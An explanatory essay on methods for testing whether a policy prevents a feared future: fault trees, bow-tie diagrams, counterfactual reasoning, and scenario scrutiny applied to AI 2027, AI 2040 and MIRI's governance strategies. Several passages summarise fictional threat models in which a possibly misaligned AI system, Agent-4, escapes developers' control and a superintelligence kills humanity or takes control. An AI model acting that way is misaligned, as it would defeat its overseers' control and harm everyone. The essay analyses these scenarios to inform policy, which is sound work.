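Whether a policy counts as having prevented something depends on the end date the analyst chooses. If a treaty postpones a war from 2029 to 2039, it will look like a complete success in a test that ends in 2030 and appear to have had no effect in one that ends in 2050. Levy asks for the same precision in claims about the past. Someone who claims that there would have been no war without the assassination in 1914 should specify whether they mean a war between Austria and Serbia or a world war, and whether they mean that summer or the next several years.

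The same problem arises with a risk that recurs every year. As Convergence Analysis notes, a 1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. Suppose a policy halves the annual chance and nothing else changes. Over ten years the total risk falls from 9.6 to 4.9 per cent, so the policy appears to halve it. Over a century it falls from 63 to 39 per cent, and over five centuries from 99 to 92 per cent. Convergence Analysis would prefer strategies that keep reducing the annual risk, but accepts that a more achievable policy could "buy time" to develop one. Delay can therefore be very valuable, provided that people use the time to develop such a strategy.

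When a feared outcome is a matter of degree, whether a policy prevents it depends on where the analyst draws the line. Suppose a government defines its feared future as a pandemic that kills more than a million people. A policy that cuts deaths from 1.1 million to 900,000 counts as prevention, but one that cuts them from 10 million to 1.2 million does not, although it saves 44 times as many lives. Reporting the whole range of damage with and without the policy is safer than reporting only whether the outcome crossed the line.

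### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Someone has to list the other routes to an outcome to find out whether there are any. Engineers do this with fault trees, which came out of American missile and aerospace programmes in the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, describes the method. The analyst starts with an unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards through its causes to basic events that need no further explanation.

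Two kinds of gate connect the events. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that any one of the causes under an OR gate is enough to produce the event above it. An AND gate requires all of its causes to occur.

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. Each minimal cut set is one way the disaster can happen, and if a set contains only one event, that event alone can cause it. The analyst can also invert the tree to find the smallest sets of events that would have to be prevented to rule out the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest calling these "minimal prevention sets".

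In a hypothetical example, two governments may go to war if there is an AI race between them (X) and either a cyberattack that one blames on the other (Y) or a collision between their warships (Z). They may also go to war over a territorial dispute unrelated to AI (W), even if none of the other events occurs. The four events are independent, with invented probabilities of 0.5 for X, 0.2 for Y, 0.1 for Z and 0.02 for W. The minimal cut sets are {X, Y}, {X, Z} and {W}.

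The chance that at least one of Y and Z occurs is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. The chance that X occurs along with at least one of them is 0.5 × 0.28, or 0.14. Adding W gives the total risk:

P(war) = 1 − (1 − 0.14) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.157, or 15.7 per cent

A common shortcut is to add the probabilities of the cut sets, which gives 17 per cent here. This counts some futures twice, since a cyberattack and a collision could both happen, but it works well when the probabilities are small.

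| Event | Probability | Risk of war if a policy removes it | Risk of war if it is certain to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (race) | 50% | 2.0% | 29.4% |
| Y (cyberattack) | 20% | 6.9% | 51.0% |
| Z (collision) | 10% | 11.8% | 51.0% |
| W (territory) | 2% | 14.0% | 100% |

Suppose the planners' written scenario is the one with the race and the cyberattack. A policy that removes Y prevents this scenario, so a team that tested the policy only against it would report total success, even though the risk of war would still be 6.9 per cent. Removing X would leave a risk of 2 per cent, because both routes that involve AI depend on the race. The written scenario has a 10 per cent chance of happening, but removing Y lowers the risk by only 8.8 points. This is because in about 12 per cent of the futures that contain both the race and the cyberattack, a collision or the territorial dispute would have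 caused the war anyway.

No single policy here rules out war; that would require removing both X and W, or all three of Y, Z and W. The last column of the table is also useful for choosing what to monitor. Removing W achieves little because W is so unlikely, but W is well worth watching for because war is certain if it happens.

Adoption and compliance change the comparison. If the policy against Y has a 50 per cent chance of being adopted, the risk is 11.3 per cent, halfway between 15.7 and 6.9. If the people it binds comply 80 per cent of the time, and it does nothing when they don't, the risk rises to 12.2 per cent. A treaty to end the race would presumably be harder to pass than a policy against cyberattacks, and it would need about a 64 per cent chance of adoption to reduce the risk as much as a cyberattack policy that was certain to pass and to work.

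These results also depend on the events being independent. Suppose cyberattacks occur only during a race, with Y's overall probability still at 20 per cent. The risk of war is then 24.5 per cent, and removing Y reduces it by twice as much as before. People may also respond to the policy. If governments that can no longer attack each other's computers send out more warships, and the chance of a collision doubles to 20 per cent, removing Y leaves a risk of 11.8 per cent. If the chance of a collision rises to 28 per cent, the policy doesn't reduce the risk of war at all.

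Stamatelatos and colleagues warn of a related risk, that one manufacturing defect can make several identical valves fail together. Three separate safeguards on an AI system could also fail together if they all relied on the same model to detect problems.

They also stress that a fault tree contains only the causes the analyst considers realistic, not every possible cause. This is a serious limitation for a prevention test because leaving out causes tends to make the policy look more effective than it is. An analyst who forgot the territorial dispute would conclude that ending the race made war impossible. An analyst who also forgot the collision would conclude the same about stopping cyberattacks.

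Engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether to start from failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues argue that people agree more easily on what counts as failure than on what counts as success, and that in practice a system has fewer ways to fail than to succeed. Analysts covered the Minuteman nuclear missile with just three fault trees, for events such as an accidental ignition of its motor. Convergence Analysis suggests that for AI it may be more useful to start from "theories of victory", or ways in which humanity avoids catastrophe, because it is easier to design a strategy for reaching one particular outcome than for avoiding many. It also doubts that a simple cause-and-effect diagram can capture such complex and unprecedented dynamics.

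Both positions are reasonable for their own subjects. Engineers can list a missile's parts and test them, but nobody can do that for relations between the United States and China. Even with a theory of victory, though, planners still need to look for ways their plan could fail, because the plan has to survive them.

Much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk does not yet include this kind of analysis. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a technical workshop, says that this literature describes actors, capabilities and pathways to harm, but that policymakers would find it difficult to use directly for setting priorities or comparing policies.

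### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram shows ways to prevent an unwanted event and limit its damage. In *The bowtie model for assessing risk*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) starts from a hazard, something with the potential to cause harm, and puts the loss of control over it in the middle. Possible causes go on the left and possible consequences on the right. The analyst then adds preventive controls on the left and controls that limit the damage on the right. The CAA's *What does the bowtie show?* recommends the diagram for finding both existing controls and gaps, and notes that a workshop with pen and paper is enough.

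*The Perils of Agency* (2026) is a study of how developers deal with the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Participants put a risk they had tried to reduce at the centre of a bow-tie diagram. The interviewer asked them for the risk's root causes, then for the controls they had used to stop each cause from producing it, and the difficulties and trade-offs of those controls. These are good questions for the supporters of any policy, because answering them requires saying which cause the policy acts on.

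The same policy can belong on either side of the diagram, however, depending on which event is in the middle. A telephone line between Washington and Beijing belongs on the right if that event is the start of an AI race, because it helps the two governments manage a race that has already begun. If the event is the outbreak of war, the telephone line belongs on the left, as prevention. Calling a policy "preventive" is therefore not very informative without naming the event it is meant to prevent.

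Unlike a fault tree, the diagram normally draws each cause as a separate line into the centre, so it doesn't show that a race and a cyberattack might cause a disaster only if they happen together. Analysts who need to show such combinations can put a fault tree on the left. On the right they can put an event tree, which starts with the event and branches forward according to which safeguards work.

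### What makes a counterfactual credible?

Nobody can observe what happens both with and without a policy. If the two governments sign a treaty, for example, we can't see what would have happened without it. Historians face the same problem when they ask how the past could have gone differently, and they have argued for decades about whether such counterfactuals are a serious method. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed six criteria for judging them. An analyst should state clearly what changes and what follows, make assumptions that don't contradict each other, change as little history as possible, stay consistent with established theories, stay consistent with established statistics, and rely on principles that have testable implications elsewhere.

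The rule about changing little history is the easiest to apply. Levy's example is Al Gore winning the 2000 American presidential election, which would have taken only a few different ballots in Florida. Most of the world would have been the same, so one can ask whether Gore would have invaded Iraq. The political scientist Frank Harvey argues that he probably would have. Imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is much less useful, because whatever made it democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could tell whether democracy had prevented the Cold War.

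Levy accepts counterfactuals in which leaders take an option they came close to choosing, but not one they ignored because they lacked the resources or would have suffered politically at home. By this standard, we can usefully ask what would have happened if the US Senate had approved a treaty that fell two votes short, but not what would have happened if a world government had owned every data centre.

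In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) argues that a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, using breakfast as an example. What Virmajoki would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen depends on why there was none. If nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. If the children had finished the oatmeal, Virmajoki would have eaten bread. To learn what effect the oatmeal itself has, one would remove it and leave the rest of the kitchen unchanged, which is what Pearl's "do" means.

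The right way to define a policy's effect is to compare two worlds that differ only in whether the policy is adopted, but governments don't adopt policies in isolation. If a treaty could pass only after a frightening accident, any world with the treaty has already had the accident. The analyst therefore needs to ask how the policy would come about as well as what it would do, and to separate the policy's benefit from that of whatever made it possible.

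Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have managed almost as well without railways, partly because people would have developed the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that technology good enough to build cars would have been good enough to build railways. Someone could make the same mistake about AI by claiming both that an American pause would slow China, because Chinese developers depend on copying American ones, and that a treaty is urgent, because China would otherwise overtake a cautious America. Either claim might be true, but the first makes the second less likely.

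Keeping a scenario consistent with known causes is hard in international politics, which has few established laws. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is less worried and would map the futures that each theory allows. The map helps most when a policy works under all the theories. Where the theories disagree, somebody still has to judge which has the better evidence.

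Long scenarios warrant particular caution. A chain of ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, has about a 35 per cent chance of happening in full. Levy recommends moderately specific counterfactuals that cover a fairly short period.

The demand for testable implications is probably the most useful for policy, because an analyst can often check one link in the chain without waiting for the disaster. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied assassination attempts on national leaders, reasoning that whether an attempt succeeds is largely a matter of chance. Levy reports that successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, whereas failed ones did not. This supports the general idea that who leads a country matters, though it doesn't settle what would have happened in 1914. Similarly, a law requiring outside tests of AI models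 depends on testers being able to find dangerous faults, and researchers can check this ability today by planting faults in models and counting how many the testers find.

Virmajoki objects that a prediction may fail because a background assumption is wrong, and that decisions about the future can't wait for slow tests of social theories. Both points are fair, and they are reasons to start with the links that people can test quickly. For the links that nobody can test, Levy recommends comparing the favoured story with its strongest rival by the same criteria. For a treaty, someone should write the most plausible account in which both governments sign and the war happens anyway.

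## How is a policy tested inside a written scenario?

One way to test whether a policy would prevent a feared future is to write out what would happen if the policy existed. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a disciplined way to do this, called scenario scrutiny. It was published by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI and is directed by Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Turner and Kokotajlo think many proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, prove inadequate when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they help.

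Turner and Kokotajlo give no formal procedure, but their advice comes to roughly this:

1. Write a plausible future in which governments adopt the proposal and the world is better for it.
2. At each point in the story, ask what happens next.
3. Check that each actor is following its incentives, and give a reason wherever one isn't.
4. Change an assumption and see whether the story survives. For example, the head of an AI company might secretly want to be a dictator.
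5. Revise the proposal or the story, and publish both so that others can attack them.

The law in the earlier example requires outside testers to examine powerful AI models before release. A developer whose best model would probably fail the tests may keep it private and use it to speed up its own research. The law's supporters then have to extend the law to private use or explain why developers would release their best models anyway.

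For the third step, Turner and Kokotajlo suggest asking "Is the world in equilibrium?" They mean that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what everyone else is doing. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium. If aᵢ is one actor's action, a₋ᵢ is what all the others do, and uᵢ is how well the actor fares, then for every alternative action aᵢ′

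uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

Suppose two governments sign a treaty to pause AI development. Each would gain 10 units by cheating unnoticed and lose 30 if caught, and p is the chance of getting caught. The expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p, which is positive whenever p is below 25 per cent. Anyone writing a scenario in which both governments keep the treaty therefore has to explain how inspectors would catch at least a quarter of attempts to cheat.

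A reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that governments often don't follow their incentives, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The reply was that asking whether actors follow their incentives is only a sanity check. Needing a major actor to go strongly against its incentives counts against a plan, but the plan's supporters can still argue that the actor will do so. Another reader wanted each story to state who is allowed to decide and who can overrule them. This would be useful because a government may have strong incentives to pause AI development but lack the legal power to do it.

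### Six weaknesses

Turner and Kokotajlo list six weaknesses that writing a scenario can expose.

- The proposal may do little more than appeal to values nobody opposes. They call this an "applause light", and their example is a call for democratic, multinational development of AGI. To put it in a story, a writer would have to decide which countries take part and what they vote on.
- It may rest on a bad analogy. Retraining schemes may have suited earlier waves of automation, in which displaced workers moved into new kinds of job. AGI could do many of the new jobs too.
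- It may have consequences that nobody has thought through. Many people want America to beat China to AGI. The writer Gwern asks what America would then do with a lead of perhaps a year, and suggests options ranging from sabotaging China's programme to simply enjoying the economic growth.
- It may assume that people ignore their incentives. Countries that sign an agreement on AI safety would probably look for ways out of it, since they would otherwise be racing.
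- Its parts may contradict each other, or contradict its author's predictions.
- It may miss the most important part of the problem.

Turner and Kokotajlo found a contradiction in a scenario they were writing. In it, the United States and China agree to pause before either has an AI that can program better than the best humans. A robust agreement would need technology to verify what each country's computers are doing, and much of that technology did not exist. They went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it, which they named after Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. They say this changed their present-day policy priorities as well as their story.

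This is probably the best evidence that the method is useful. A short policy paper can recommend a pause and verification in the same sentence without anyone noticing that work on verification has to start years before the pause. The finding also doesn't depend much on the rest of the story, since governments that might want a verifiable agreement in 2029 should start work on verification now whatever else happens.

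### Liability law in "AI 2027"

Liability law would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Turner and Kokotajlo use it as an example of a policy that misses the important part of the problem. They test it in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

By late 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold. OpenBrain doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended, and DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using the system, but it will lose its lead if it shuts Agent-4 down. Turner and Kokotajlo can't see how this decision would change if Congress had passed a strict liability law in 2026, which would make developers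 pay for harm even if they weren't negligent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenBrain values its lead at 500 billion dollars and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Agent-4 is misaligned and will cause a disaster. If the law made it pay 3 trillion dollars for the disaster, the expected cost would be 600 billion, and OpenBrain would stop. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so if OpenBrain is worth 1 trillion, the expected cost is only 200 billion, and it carries on. If there is also only a 1 per cent chance that courts still function after a misaligned AI has taken control, the expected cost falls to 2 billion. Compulsory insurance might help with the bankruptcy problem, but not if there are no courts in which to sue the insurer.

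The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay before a catastrophe leaves no one to collect. This might well make a company more careful in ordinary times, but it would have little effect on OpenBrain in late 2027, because a lawsuit can take years and OpenBrain has two months.

The test is somewhat biased against liability, however, because it adds the law only at the moment of crisis, in a story written without it. If the law had been in force since 2026, insurers might have demanded evidence of alignment long before OpenBrain built Agent-4, and the crisis might have looked different or come later. Turner and Kokotajlo concede that the law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier. A full test would add the law on the day it takes effect and rewrite the story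 from that point.

Turner and Kokotajlo also anticipate two replies. One is that they chose the wrong scenario. A supporter of liability may be more worried about terrorists using an AI system to make a weapon. In that future the courts survive the attack, so the developer can expect to pay damages and has a reason to take precautions. They accept this, and say the question then becomes which future is more plausible.

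The other reply is that liability is only meant to solve part of the problem. Suppose misuse accounts for 30 per cent of the risk of catastrophe, and liability would prevent a third of that share. The law would remove 10 per cent of the total risk, an excellent result for a single law. But a test inside *AI 2027* would put its effect at zero. Turner and Kokotajlo accept this too, and think their method is most useful for "grand plan" proposals. For a more modest policy, they suggest writing a scenario in which it makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far it departs from the expected future.

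Both replies seem right, so the example shows only that liability is not enough for someone whose main fear is a race with misaligned AI, not that it is a bad policy. Turner and Kokotajlo say that many people who recommend liability have this fear.

### The two endings of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* has two endings, which split in late 2027 when a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using an AI system called Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee goes back to an older system and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. According to Pethokoukis's summary in *Superintelligence soon* (2026), the race ends with a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) killing everyone with a bioweapon. The slowdown ends with an American committee in control of superintelligence, in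 a world that is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way", though the committee could keep power like a dictator.

The two endings of AI 2027 follow from different decisions at the same branch point, and humanity survives only in the slowdown ending. The pair resembles a prevention test, but in the slowdown ending the US government also takes most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American competitors and gives it to OpenBrain. This transfer more than doubles OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power and lets it slow down without immediately falling behind China. A reader therefore can't tell whether caution would have been enough without the transfer. To find out, someone would have to write two more endings, one with caution and no transfer, and the other with the transfer and no caution.

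Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote the two endings in different ways. They say they wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again, without aiming for any particular conclusion. This produced the race ending. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. So they reached the race ending by reasoning forward, but chose the slowdown's hopeful outcome first and then found a way to get there. It would be a mistake to give the two endings equal weight, and they don't ask readers to. They described the whole work as an attempt at accurate prediction, not a recommendation.

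Comparing two endings by the same authors can show which decision they consider critical and what else they think has to go right. In the slowdown ending, for example, researchers align a superintelligence within months once they are careful. If that is too optimistic, the slowdown could finish much like the other ending. Because both endings rest on the same beliefs about how AI works, comparing them is like running one computer model twice with different settings, and the contrast can't count as evidence for those beliefs.

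*AI 2027*'s authors no longer treat its second ending as a success. In 2026 they wrote that the scenario had predicted either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. By that account, the slowdown prevents extinction but still leads to the concentration of power.

### "AI 2040" as a test of its own plan

In 2025 Turner and Kokotajlo promised a scenario showing how the US government should act, along with a "policy playbook" arguing for the recommendations. The AI Futures Project published the scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026, and its plan is called Plan A. The scenario has more than a dozen supplements, which seem to serve the same purpose as the playbook, though none is called that. They include a list of assumptions, an analysis of how the agreement might decline, and plans for verification, transparency and security.

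Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the two governments jointly raise the permitted level of capability. Superintelligence arrives in 2040; they say it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

The authors say that Plan A's adoption is a recommendation and its later effects are predictions. The scenario assumes one requirement of a prevention claim, that the policy arrives in time, and tests whether it would then work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains that the authors made America wise "by narrative fiat" but had every other country behave believably and try to thwart America when it had reason to.

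That makes compliance the most demanding part of the test. China and America would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through customer records and power use, and move them into data centres that both sides inspect. The authors estimate that these measures would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They then assume that China cheats as much as it can and uses the remaining 1.5 per cent for a secret military AI project. They calculate that this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves very rapidly. This is one reason the plan ends in about 2040 instead of holding AI back indefinitely.

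Larsen (2026) acknowledges in *Plan A* that the estimate is shaky. The team's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 3.5 and 8. If the same rule applied twice, a secret project with a hundredth of the computing power would be 36 times slower, with a range of about 12 to 64, so an explosion that would otherwise take one year could take about 12 to 64 years. At the low end, the secret project would finish at about the same time as the official one. Larsen also says that the plan partly depends on governments eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent the theft of AI models, since a cheat with a stolen model would start much further ahead.

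The other half of the rule, that America is wise, attracted more criticism. Semafor's *View* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would like the deal because it gets access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If America kept its lead instead, China would see the deal as containment. The scenario can't test whether Washington would make those concessions, because it assumes that America is wise.

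A scenario can legitimately assume that a policy is adopted, provided nobody mistakes the result for a forecast. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues say that their scenario is not their best guess about the future, but they consider it "plausible enough to aim for".

Some implausibility is also unavoidable, because a future in which nothing unlikely happens is itself unlikely. If thirty independent surprises each have a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is only about 21 per cent. But this doesn't justify including any particular surprise, especially one that makes the author's plan succeed.

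### What critics found by asking what happens next

Other people quickly applied the method to Plan A. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that the plan describes in detail how to make all computing visible and how each country could destroy the other's computers if the deal breaks down, but includes almost nothing about how the two governments would decide, short of destroying those computers, whether to permit a particular use of them. For example, the scenario has no procedure for what happens if Chinese regulators consider a training method safe and American regulators do not.

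One of the authors replied under the critique that the team had debated how much structure to impose. He said they would accept a better design if someone proposed one, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the current situation. That may be true, but a scenario that leaves out a dispute over a dangerous training method has not tested the deal against one of the most likely ways it could fail.

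In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson identifies a harm that Plan A itself might cause. The plan holds back AI software while the world goes on building computers, which he compares to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable buildings. If the deal collapsed, developers could use all the new computers for AI research at once, and the intelligence explosion might go ten times faster than it would have without the deal. Larsen takes the objection seriously and suggests that someone write a version of Plan A that limits computing power more and algorithms less, which would also be easier to enforce.

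The policy analyst Séb Krier objected to the format, arguing that it is "not very hard" to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that the detail can make the scenario seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* disputes this, saying that its authors often had to drop ideas they liked because those ideas contradicted other parts of the story.

Both could be right. Requiring consistency rules out many stories, which makes writing one hard, but plenty of consistent stories remain and the author chooses among them. Krier also worries that the plan's monitoring powers would help a repressive state. The authors answer that governments can already see into data centres if they want to, and that publishing what they see would spread power more widely. If Krier wrote a story from the same starting point, it would presumably go differently.

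Scenario scrutiny let critics find these specific problems, which is a point in its favour. Nobody could have noticed a missing procedure for disputes in a plan that merely called for international cooperation. But the project took about a year and was still published with these gaps, so the method seems to work best when people who dislike the plan apply it. Larsen wants more scenarios for rival plans, including an indefinite halt and a single international project to develop AI, and notes that nobody has worked any of them out in as much depth. Until somebody does, a comparison will be unfair to Plan A, because its faults are visible, and also to its rivals, because nobody has shown that they can work at all.

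### MIRI's four strategies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, uses the word "scenario" differently. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios, each of which is a strategy for governing AI.

Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios on their risk of four kinds of catastrophe. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies developing AI under little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

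| Strategy | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Unlike a single story, this approach lets the reader compare several strategies on the same four risks. If a policy prevents misuse but makes war more likely, the reader sees both effects. For each strategy, Barnett and Scher also ask what would have to be true for it to work, how it could change into another one, and what a successful end would look like. Where they lack answers, they pose research questions, about 400 in total.

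These scenarios change the world along with the policy, so the threats don't stay fixed. Some of the low risk of war in the top row may come from whatever made a halt possible rather than from the halt itself, just as some of the peace after an arms treaty between friendly governments may come from their friendship.

The ratings also describe each strategy once it is in place. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" separately, as a disadvantage of a halt. Someone choosing what to campaign for has to consider both a strategy's effect and its chance of adoption, since a weaker measure that governments would probably adopt may reduce the risk more than a halt they would probably reject.

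Barnett and Scher also draw a rough tree of how one strategy might lead to another. It assumes the world avoids catastrophe at every step and leaves out "the myriad failures". The tree is useful for finding routes to success, while a fault tree of the same subject would contain mostly those failures.

### What a successful story establishes

If nobody can write a plausible story in which a policy works, that is a warning sign, but a plausible story shows little more than that the policy might work. Turner and Kokotajlo compare the story to a blueprint that a builder submits with a bid for a contract. The customer should not award the contract merely because a blueprint exists, but can reasonably reject builders who have none.

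A successful story at most makes it credible that the outcome H can be avoided under the policy, meaning that P(H | do(policy)) is less than 1. The claim that the policy prevents H requires P(H | do(policy)) to be well below P(H | do(no policy)). Even doing nothing meets the weaker standard, since anyone can write a plausible future in which AI progress stalls and no government needs to act. The UK government's Slow Burn scenario comes close to this.

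Suppose, as a rough illustration, that authors can write a convincing success story for 90 per cent of good policies and 60 per cent of bad ones, and that the reader starts out thinking a policy is as likely to be good as bad. A successful story raises the chance that it is good from 50 to 60 per cent, while a failed attempt lowers it to 20 per cent. The failure changes the estimate more because it is rarer among good policies than bad ones, though an author's lack of imagination can also cause it.

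The same author chooses both the threat and the remedy, which can bias the test. An author who favours a treaty can make the danger a race between two governments that a treaty could end. One who favours better security can have spies steal a model. Neither has to be dishonest, because people usually favour the remedy for the danger they find most plausible. But each story contains mainly the routes to disaster that its author's policy blocks, so analysts look for the other cut sets, meaning other combinations of events that would be enough to cause the disaster.

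A partial solution is to divide the work. One group could first write a threat that the others can't change, a second could add the policy, and a third, preferably made up of people who oppose the policy, could decide how everyone affected responds. Role-playing exercises do something similar by having a different person play each actor. A single author can at least follow Levy's advice about rival stories and publish the most plausible story in which the policy fails alongside the one in which it succeeds.

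### How stories affect judgement

Detailed stories also change what their readers and writers believe. This matters when powerful people read a scenario. JD Vance, the US vice president, read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Turner and Kokotajlo warn that their method can create false confidence, and that authors who write a scenario in great detail may overestimate its likelihood because they can imagine it so easily. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic.

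The best-known evidence concerns the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

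The longer story can't be more likely, because every future with both events is also one in which relations end. But the invasion gives a reason for the break, which made the longer story easier to believe. Scenario writers give reasons like this on almost every page. "The United States and China sign a treaty after a frightening accident" may well sound more probable than "the United States and China sign a treaty", although it describes fewer futures.

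Just imagining an event can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people shortly before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory was more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. They had learned nothing new about the election, so a reader who finishes *AI 2040* thinking a US–China deal is more likely should ask which new fact justifies the change.

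Philip Tetlock found that even experts judge a future more likely after imagining how it could happen. In experiments he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists estimated the chances of various political futures, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, and then worked through scenarios leading to them. Afterwards they raised their estimates for so many mutually exclusive futures that the probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent. The effect was stronger among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and were otherwise the better forecasters, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. The foxes seem to have found each new scenario easier to believe.

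Other researchers have found benefits. In a study reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker had business students estimate ranges for uncertain quantities before and after they built scenarios, and their ranges widened. This is usually an improvement, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because people believe detailed stories too readily and so take seriously a future they would otherwise have ignored.

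In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared scenario planning with conventional strategic planning in an experiment with management students. They found that scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced the framing effect, in which describing the same facts as a gain rather than a loss changes what people choose.

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked transport experts to judge possible infrastructure investments before and after considering them in a scenario. The experts came to favour an investment more if it would be useful in that scenario and less if it would not. Experts who had considered several scenarios tended to prefer more flexible investments.

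These results are more compatible than they seem, because scenarios make more futures seem possible. That helps people who have considered too few futures, but harms those who were already considering many or who have to divide 100 per cent probability among them. Scenario scrutiny, however, often involves a single detailed future, and the experts in Phadnis and colleagues' study changed their minds depending on which future they had just considered. A reader is therefore likely to underrate liability law after finishing *AI 2027* and to overrate it after reading about a terrorist attack.

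None of these experiments asked people to write a success story for a policy they already supported, so nobody knows how much doing so inflates their confidence. Researchers could easily find out by asking a policy's supporters to estimate its chance of success, having half write a success story and half write the most plausible failure, and then asking everyone for a new estimate.

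## What do crisis exercises show about prevention?

The author of a written scenario decides how everyone in it behaves. The organisers of a crisis exercise give up some of that control by describing an emergency to a group of people, often officials, and letting them argue about what to do. Most exercises test preparedness, since the emergency has already begun when the exercise starts. The RAND Corporation's "Day After" method is unusual because the players also go back to the time before the crisis and consider what somebody should have done.

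### The "Day After" method

RAND used the method in a study for the US Air Force of what the spread of nuclear weapons would mean for American strategy after the Cold War. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe four series of exercises, each about a different crisis:

- Moscow loses central control of the Soviet arsenal, and several new authorities end up with nuclear weapons.
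- A nuclear-armed country in the Middle East challenges American power in the region.
- A regional enemy attacks an American ally in Korea with nuclear weapons.
- Two hostile neighbours in South Asia, neither closely allied with the United States, fight a nuclear war.

In all, 239 people took part in at least one exercise. They came from the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress, the intelligence agencies, think tanks and the press, and 39 worked for RAND. Groups of 6 to 12 played advisers preparing for a meeting with the president, and wrote the president a memo at the end of each of three steps.

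1. In "The Day Of", something important changes in the nuclear situation, and the advisers recommend a response.
2. In "The Day After", somebody in the same crisis has used a nuclear weapon.
3. In "The Day Before", the players return to a time months or years before the crisis and discuss which policies the United States should adopt now.

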